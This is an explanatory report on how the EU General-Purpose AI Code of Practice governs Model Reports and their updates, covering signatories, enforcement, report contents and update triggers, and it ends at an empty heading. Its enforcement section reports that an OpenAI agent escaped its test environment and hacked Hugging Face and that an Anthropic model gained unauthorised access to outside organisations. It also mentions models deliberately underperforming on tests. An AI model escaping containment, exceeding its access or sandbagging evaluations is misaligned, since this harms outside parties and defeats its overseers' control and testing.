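# Model Reports and Their Updates under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

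## The AI Act, the Code and the companies that signed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter (a signatory) promises, among other things, to send a Model Report to the AI Office before it releases such a model. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Each report covers one model's risks, tests and safeguards, and the signatory also promises to update it when the model or its risks change.

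Developers often release several versions of a model within a year, so they may have to update a model report more often than they have to file a new one. How far either duty binds a company depends on what the Act requires and which parts of the Code the company signed.

### Which models the law covers

The Act places its duties on the provider of a model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. A provider in California has the same duties as one in Paris.

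Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model. *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) explains that the definition covers models trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, which means that the model learns by predicting pieces of the data, without anyone having to label them. The model must also be general enough to do many distinct tasks competently. The definition has no numerical threshold, so the Commission's guidelines add one. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives it as more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training, for models that can generate language.

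General-purpose models with systemic risk are a smaller class that carries extra duties. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the guideline figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. Further training of an existing model adds to the total.

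A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception to the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

### What the Act requires

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models for the authorities and for the companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

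For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds four more. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack or theft.

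The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these large-scale risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to assess its risks and be able to show that it did so. The article does not mention Model Reports, and the Act does not specify what form the evidence should take. The Model Report, its timing and its update rules all come from the Code, so it matters a great deal which companies signed.

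### What signing does and does not do

The Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. Of its ten commitments, the first is to write a Framework, a company-wide document on how the signatory assesses and limits systemic risk, and the seventh is to file Model Reports.

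The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Under the Code's own terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its obligations. A signatory could file every report on time and still breach Article 55, for instance because its safeguards were too weak for the risks it described. Under the Act, only a European harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that providers can follow instead of the Code, would create a legal presumption of compliance.

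Signatories get an easier relationship with the regulator. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission says that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they benefit from increased trust. It also promised to be patient at the start, saying that a company that had not implemented every commitment immediately after signing would not necessarily have broken its word. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

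A company that does not sign the Code has to show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life, and it expects to ask about modifications, among other things. So a non-signatory is not bound by the Code's formal rules for updating Model Reports, but it may well have to explain new versions of its models if the AI Office asks.

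Providers can sign the Code or withdraw from it at any time. They can also opt out of a chapter, but they then lose the benefit of signing for the corresponding article of the AI Act. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. Nothing on the Commission's page suggests that existing signatures carry over automatically to a new version.

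### Who signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. Eight are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias. The list does not include Meta or the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

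Not all 21 signatories owe Model Reports. Many are small or specialist firms, and a signatory with no systemic-risk model has nothing to file under the Safety and Security chapter unless it volunteers one of its other models. In practice, the chapter applies mainly to the few signatories with frontier models, most of them American companies.

Signatories also have a forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The Taskforce is meant to help companies apply the Code coherently. It does not decide whether any of them has complied.

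Two American developers took a different course from the rest:

| Company | Transparency and Copyright chapters | Safety and Security chapter | Model Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 21 full signatories | Signed | Signed | Owed for each systemic-risk model |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed | Owed on the same terms |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not owed, but Meta must show by other means that it meets Article 55 |

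#### xAI's partial signature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter alone. In its post on X it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were seriously harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached.

xAI's partial signature makes no difference for Model Reports, because xAI took on all ten safety commitments on the same terms as Google or OpenAI. It gave up the easier way to show compliance on transparency and copyright, and the European Commission notes that it must do so through alternative adequate means.

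xAI has since become part of SpaceX. The Commission's September 2026 list still had the signature under the name xAI, and there is no public sign of a withdrawal. The signature therefore appears to stand, though the entry leaves open which company within the merged group now answers for it.

#### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," said Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. In a LinkedIn post quoted in City AM's *Meta*, he also argued that this overreach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them.

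EU officials answered that signing was optional but that non-signatories might face greater scrutiny, according to BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025), which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

Kaplan had a point about scope, at least in a narrow sense, because the Code is much more specific than Article 55. With the Model Report, for example, signatories take on a filing and deadlines that the Act does not spell out. But the Act's general duties are demanding too, and a regulator needs a standard for judging compliance with them. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code, so the Code is likely to be that standard for Meta as well.

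Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by Article 55. It must evaluate any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would not change this. The Act exempts open-source models from part of Article 53, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which include frontier releases. Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3, then its most capable model, and had not decided whether to publish its weights.

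### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only a year later, on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

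The Commission, acting through the AI Office, now has four main powers over providers. It can demand documents and information (Article 91) and evaluate a model, with access to it if necessary (Article 92). It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also impose fines (Article 101) of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, which includes the big developers.

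The AI Office has a small staff to exercise these powers. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff members work on AI safety. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office took its first formal step by sending requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative, and reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

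Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Signatories have to address similar matters in their Model Reports. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

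The most prominent cases so far concern two signatories. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

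No fine or finding has followed. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No result from the August requests is public either.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Stanciuc reports the opposing view of Bloomberg's sources, who think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Either way, the dispute is about what companies do with models before release. The duty to file a Model Report arises from the release itself, which the research exemption does not cover.

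Checking Model Reports is a harder problem. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society and other civil society groups argued that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers say about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, the letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

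## What a Model Report contains and who sees it

A Model Report sets out the results of a risk assessment that a company must carry out before it releases a model. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains the rules for both the report and the assessment.

### The risk assessment behind the report

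The full risk assessment has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks its model could create, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and goes back to the first step. It may release the model only once it finds the risks acceptable. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still fit the model.

Every company must assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

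- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
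- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

To analyse a risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a malicious user could, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. They must also guard against models that underperform on purpose when they detect a test. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

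The company then judges the risks by criteria it wrote in its own Framework. For the four risks above, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and the company has to leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in fixing the criteria beforehand, since a company then cannot loosen them at will when it wants to release a model. Companies can still revise their Frameworks, but they have to record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version.

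### The contents, measure by measure

Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model's design, training and abilities, and how it differs from the company's other models. It also covers how people use the model, including the company's own use of it to develop or oversee AI models. The company must describe the versions that are on the market, in use or about to be released, and how their risks and safeguards differ.

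The Code usually treats a "model" as a family of versions, which may have different tools, further training or weaker safeguards. The risk assessment has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, so a single report can deal with both a public chatbot and a less restricted version for selected customers.

The company also has to provide a specification of how it wants the model to behave. This includes the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message).

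**The reasons for release (Measure 7.2).** The company gives its acceptance justification, a detailed argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It also explains how it decided to go ahead and whether governments, external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to release because a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. That justification would no longer hold if users found a reliable way around the filter, or if the company offered a version without it.

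These failure conditions matter more for later updates than anything else in the report. If one of them comes true, the company has grounds to update the report, so by writing the conditions it helps decide when an update is due. The AI Office can hold a company to a precise condition more easily than to a vague one, such as "a significant change in capabilities", which leaves a lot of room for argument. Still, a company cannot avoid updates by writing weak conditions, because the Code lists other grounds for updating.

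Measure 7.3 requires the company to report all test results that help explain the model's systemic risks. The company must describe how it ran and scored each test, and compare the scores across versions and, where possible, with human performance. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, which let the AI Office read what the model did instead of relying on a score. Five samples will reveal a common problem but can easily miss a rarer one. If the company had scored 5% of the outputs wrongly, five random samples would contain none of the errors about 77% of the time. The AI Office would need about 59 samples to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. It can ask for more than five, and the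 company must then supply a sufficiently large number.

The company also describes its safeguards and their limitations, which attackers it is trying to keep out, and how it protects the model against theft. Finally, it outlines its plans for the next six months: how it intends to develop the model, how future versions may differ, and what safeguards it intends to add. These plans give the AI Office early notice of new versions but are not binding.

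**External reports (Measure 7.4).** The company provides any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, and explains its choice of evaluators. The Code requires external testing by default. A company can skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means no riskier than a model whose risks already count as acceptable. A company can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

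The value of an external report depends on the access evaluators had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access to models and information, and little time. They add that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The Code does state that access can extend to a version with the fewest safeguards and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but companies still have a lot of discretion. Since the Model Report must describe the evaluators' access, the AI Office can at least give less weight to a favourable result from a rushed test.

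**The wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5).** A company must tell the AI Office about developments in its model that could make other companies' models riskier or weaken their safety methods. Examples include a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency, or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) that people find harder to follow.

### Delivery to the AI Office

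Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can do this through a secure channel, or by publishing the report and sending a link. It may not redact anything unless national security laws require it to.

The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The Code sets aside no time for the office to read the report before release, so the company could file it on the morning of the launch and still comply.

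A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, about three weeks, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, with the information required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5. This covers why the company considers the model's risks acceptable, the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, how it decided to release the model, and any changes to the wider risk landscape. The test results, samples and external reports can wait for the full report, so the AI Office may know at launch why a company thinks its model is safe but be unable to check the evidence until weeks later.

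Small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, can give less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary. Any company can file one report for several models if readers could not understand the risk assessment of one without the others. Closely related models could qualify, but a shared launch date would not be enough.

### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, a company must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The company can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

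No full Model Report appears to be public as of early December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company documents its risk assessments in Model Reports and publishes details in system cards, the public safety documents that US developers issue with their models. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists system cards and model documentation, but not Model Reports, among the resources for customers preparing for the AI Act.

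CSET criticised these rules when the Code came out, arguing that such limited disclosure significantly reduces public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. A researcher who doubts a company's test results cannot look at the samples, or compare the company's failure conditions with what happened after release. Most of the checking therefore falls to the AI Office. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter worried about the office's capacity, and in their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they backed a call for 100 staff in its AI safety unit, far more than now work on AI safety there.

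There are good reasons to keep much of a Model Report confidential, though. It describes the weaknesses of a model's safeguards and the company's defences against theft, information that would help attackers. Sample outputs from a biological weapons test could themselves be dangerous, and a company's development plans would be useful to competitors. Companies may also be more candid when they write for a regulator that has to protect their information, as the AI Office does under Article 78 of the AI Act.

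These reasons support removing material from a public version, but not refusing to publish one. Since Measure 10.2 already allows removals, the Code could have required a summary for every systemic-risk model with little risk to security.

Independent evaluators may never see the Model Report, but they can test the model themselves and compare their results with the company's public statements. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The evaluators can publish their findings, and the company cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

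### How good the evidence is

Model Reports are confidential, so outside reviewers have to rely largely on public documents. Their criticisms of those documents probably apply to the Model Reports to some extent, since both are likely to draw on many of the same tests.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares the public reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. All three came out before the Code, which now sets a common minimum for what the AI Office receives. Public documents are still hard to verify, as the Norwegian research laboratory Simula found in its 2026 review of an Anthropic system card, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

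Even when companies report on the same topics, their results may not be comparable. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. It also found that they mostly evaluate the standard release and pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give approved users access on special terms. There is little visibility into how companies monitor and respond to new findings before and after release.

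The gap in testing is worrying because trusted access can considerably change a model's biological risk. Measure 7.1 requires a company to describe how safeguards differ between versions of its model, but the company could describe a less restricted version accurately without having tested it as thoroughly as the public one.

Safeguards are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found that there was no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they should be strengthened as models become more capable. If two companies report that their filters are effective, the AI Office may struggle to tell whose are better.

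In its October report, GovAI recommends that companies use a standard format to report biological uplift, meaning how much a model increases someone's ability to cause biological harm. It also wants them to report how well their safeguards withstand misuse, and to link each capability threshold to a named response. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

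A standard format would still leave companies with difficult judgements to make. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Martino Lena argues that companies often present value judgements as technical choices. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task but declined to. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than missing a danger. OpenAI partly disclosed the choice, but the system card did not distinguish it from a technical one.

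Martino Lena's other examples include OpenAI's decision to release Astra. The company reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests would not necessarily settle whether that was acceptable. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Companies would have to place their decisions on this list and explain the principles behind them, but could still decide as they saw fit.

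Martino Lena's examples come from public documents, and the confidential reports may explain more. Under Measure 7.2, a signatory that releases a model with less readable reasoning has to explain to the AI Office why the risks are still acceptable. Under Measure 7.3, it must describe how it scored its tests, but it doesn't have to explain why it chose that method. Some of those reasons belong in separate records that signatories keep under Measure 10.1, which cover key risk decisions and justifications for the methods they rely on. The AI Office can request these records, so it can already uncover many of the judgements Martino Lena is concerned about, but it has to know what to ask for.

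## When a changed model needs an updated report

A company that changes its model after release does not always have to send the AI Office an updated report. It must first decide whether the result is a new model or a new version of an existing one. If it is a new version, the company must then decide whether the change weakens its argument for releasing the model.

### New model or new version

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats a model as a family of versions. When a company assesses risk, the family includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. But "model" means a single version when a company compares two models to see whether one is as safe as the other.

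The glossary does not explain how much a version must change before it becomes a new model. Companies have to look for that in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July. Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the main training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the company later does to develop that model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads this to mean that such work produces "never a new model", however much computing power it takes.

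The guidelines interpret the Act, but signatories have agreed to read the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance, so the same approach should apply to Model Reports. Product names therefore don't matter. If a company builds "Model 5" by further training "Model 4", it has a new version of Model 4 and must consider updating the report. If "Model 4.1" comes from a fresh pre-training run, it is a new model and needs its own report.

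A different rule applies when a company modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a harder case. The Commission lists it among the techniques that blur the line between one model and the next, and so it interprets "model" broadly. But it does not say whether a small model with its own pre-training run shares the lifecycle of the larger model that helped train it.

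The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It can revise them at any time but does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

The guidelines also apply the lifecycle rule to models that were on the market before August 2025, so the 2 August 2027 deadline covers those models throughout their lifecycle. A version released in 2026 would therefore seem to get the extra time if the company developed it from one of those older models. This is an inference from the text, and the Commission may not accept it for a version far more capable than the original. The EU postponed several other deadlines when it amended the Act in 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives August 2027 for older models.

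### What triggers an update

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a company to update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its acceptance justification "has been materially undermined". This can happen even if the model hasn't changed, for example when users find a way around its safeguards. Releasing a version 1.1 doesn't by itself require an updated report.

The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

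- **Failure conditions:** one of the conditions under which the company said its justification would no longer hold has come true.
- **Changes to the model:** its capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, or what its tools and setup allow it to do have changed materially or will do so. Causes include further training, new tools, or more computing power for each answer.
- **Changes in use:** people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
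- **Incidents:** a serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- **Better evidence:** new findings suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have materially improved.

It is debatable whether a large gain in capability is enough on its own to require an update. A company could argue that its justification still holds because it left a safety margin, which under the Code should allow for improvements after the assessment. But the Code lists a material change in capabilities as a ground for updating, so the company would need good evidence that its margin was wide enough.

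The wording on incidents covers near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not, and incidents involving similar models, including those of other companies. After the Hugging Face hack of 2026, OpenAI would have had grounds for an update if the agent responsible ran on a released model or one similar to it, and so would any other signatory with a similar model. Even if lawyers disputed that the hack was legally a serious incident, it could still count as a near miss. An unreleased model would have no report to update, but OpenAI would have to consider the incident when it assessed that model for release.

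Since Model Reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any company updated one after the hack. An update is separate from an incident report, which signatories must normally send within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Deadlines and delivery

To update a report, the company has to carry out the full risk assessment again, although it can reuse any parts that still apply. It then revises the report wherever necessary and adds a changelog that records how and why the report changed, with a version number and date.

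If the trigger is the company's own deliberate change to the model, the company must finish both the assessment and the report update before releasing the change. If the trigger comes from outside, such as an incident or a new testing method, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. The Code does not specify how long that is.

There is also a regular timetable for a company's most capable models. It must give the AI Office an updated report on each of them at least every six months, unless one of these exceptions applies:

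- the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and setup have not changed since the last report or update;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The Code does not cover what happens if the more capable model is late. The sensible reading is that the company then loses the exception and must update the report.

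The company must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of confirming it. The company confirms a report by obtaining the approvals that its own governance rules require. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies submit Model Reports through a secure platform called EU SEND.

This leaves a gap between finishing an update and delivering it. A company could confirm an update on a Friday, release the changed model on Monday and send the update the following Friday. It can also delay the full update by 15 business days, as with initial reports, if it sends an interim report. If those days start after the normal five, which the text seems to allow, the AI Office could wait about four weeks for the full update.

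### When a version counts as similarly safe

A company can reduce its duties by showing that a version of a model is no riskier than an older one whose risks already count as acceptable. Appendix 2 of the Code has separate tests for the older version, called the safe reference model, and the newer one. The company applies the tests risk by risk, so a version might qualify for biological risk but not for cyber offence.

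A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

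A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment. This exemption is of little use for new frontier models, which usually score well above models that old.

To count as similarly safe or safer, the other version must also meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
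- It scores no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the two, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, is likely to materially increase the risk, and there is no other reason to expect an increase.

The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If the reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

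| Duty | Does similarly safe status remove it? |
|---|---|
| Testing by external evaluators before release | Yes, for the risk in question |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | Yes, for the risk in question |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Yes |
| Six-monthly updates | Yes, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Initial full risk assessment and Model Report | No |
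| Updates when the acceptance justification is materially undermined | No |

A new model with this status still needs a Model Report, because the company must use the report to explain how the model and its reference meet the conditions (Measure 7.3) and to justify the lack of external testing (Measure 7.4). The status also does not exempt the company from internal evaluation.

### A worked example

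In this invented example, a signatory releases its most capable model in the EU on 1 March 2027. The company scores each version out of 100 on one cyber benchmark and one biology benchmark, each with a two-point margin of error. Its tests for loss of control and harmful manipulation show no change all year. The dates ignore public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Change | Cyber score | Biology score | What is due |
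|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Version 1.0 | 40 | 52 | Full risk assessment before release, and a Model Report by release |
| 3 May | Version 1.1 | 41 | 51 | No update, unless something else increases the risk |
| 12 July | Version 1.2 | 68 | 53 | Full risk assessment and update, both finished before release |
| 4 October | Version 1.2 gains a web browser and a tool for running code | 81 | 53 | Another full risk assessment and update, both finished before release |

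**Version 1.1** comes from further training of version 1.0. Its scores are within the margin of error of version 1.0's, so if the company knows of no other relevant difference, version 1.1 is similarly safe and the original justification still holds. The company can release it without updating the report, but should keep a record of the comparison because the AI Office can ask for its key risk decisions. If the company made no further changes, it could also skip the six-monthly update due by 1 September.

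**Version 1.2** scores 28 points higher on the cyber benchmark. This is a material change in capability that the company made deliberately, so it must finish the assessment and the update before 12 July. It also needs external evaluators for cyber risk. The Code's standard for testing is 20 business days, so testing should start by about 14 June. The company may be able to skip external testing for biological risk if it has no other reason to think this risk has grown.

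If the company confirms the update on Friday 9 July, it has until 16 July, four days after the release, to deliver it. If version 1.2 had come from a new pre-training run, it would have been a new model despite its version number, and the company would have had to deliver a separate Model Report by 12 July.

The new tools greatly increase what the model can do in a cyberattack, even though its weights and version number stay the same. The Code names access to additional tools as a possible reason to update the report. Giving the model a calculator instead would probably not have required an update.

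The company might have avoided the October update by planning ahead. The Code requires it to test a model with the tools it plans to add, so if it already intended in July to add the browser and the code tool, it should have tested the model with them then. If the July justification also covered the model with those tools, adding them in October would not undermine that justification. The Code does not say this outright, but it follows from the trigger for updates.

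### Small changes that add up

A company could release many versions, each only slightly more capable than the last, and argue that no single change was material. If each version in the example scored two points higher than the last on the cyber benchmark, the tenth new version would score 60, even though no single increase would exceed the margin of error.

The Code's wording makes this hard to defend. The company wrote its acceptance justification for the model it assessed, which scored 40. Measure 7.6 most naturally means that the company must ask whether that justification still holds at 60, not whether it held at 58. This is an inference, because the Code does not explicitly name a starting point for measuring change, but any other reading would defeat the rule's purpose.

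The conditions for a safe reference model support the same conclusion. A company cannot use version 1.1 as the reference for version 1.2 if version 1.1 never went through a full risk assessment of its own. It has to compare version 1.2 with version 1.0 instead, and at two points per step, version 1.2 would already score 44, which is outside the margin. This argument depends on treating each version separately, as the glossary does for comparisons.

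A changed model may also need the six-monthly update. The first exception to that update applies only if the model's capabilities "have not changed". The wording does not include "materially", so even small improvements rule the exception out. The company would then have to file the update unless it is about to release a more capable model or can show that the current one is still similarly safe for every risk.

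The update rules still leave some gaps. The regular timetable covers only a company's most capable models, so a less capable model could change for longer without a scheduled report update. Companies also choose when to run lightweight tests between full assessments, and they decide for themselves whether an increase is minor or a justification has failed. This clearly illustrates Martino Lena's argument that compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria. The AI Office can ask about changes between updates, but it may not know to ask if a company wrongly decides that no update is due.

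### The cost to harmless updates

The rules shouldn't delay most routine improvements that pose no danger. A bug fix, a change in writing style or a stronger safeguard does not undermine the acceptance justification. Even a big improvement in translation would probably not require an update if it did not affect systemic risk, since signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating such risks.

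Urgent safety fixes should not have to wait for a report update either. The duty to finish the update before release applies when a deliberate change to the model triggers it. If an incident is the trigger, the company can release a fix at once and complete the update within a reasonable time. This too is an inference, but requiring the update first would leave a known weakness open in the meantime.

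The burden is greater when a much more capable version turns out to be safe. The company may have to delay release by weeks for external testing, and in hindsight the delay achieved nothing, but the company could not have known this without the tests.

The objection is strongest against the six-monthly updates. Even a slight improvement disqualifies a model from the exception for unchanged models, so a company may have to repeat a full risk assessment even though the risk has barely changed. It can avoid this by showing that the model is similarly safe, but it must show this for every risk. The EU could relax the rule by exempting models that had not changed "materially", but that would make it easier for companies to let small changes accumulate without reporting them.

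## What US companies publish for incremental releases

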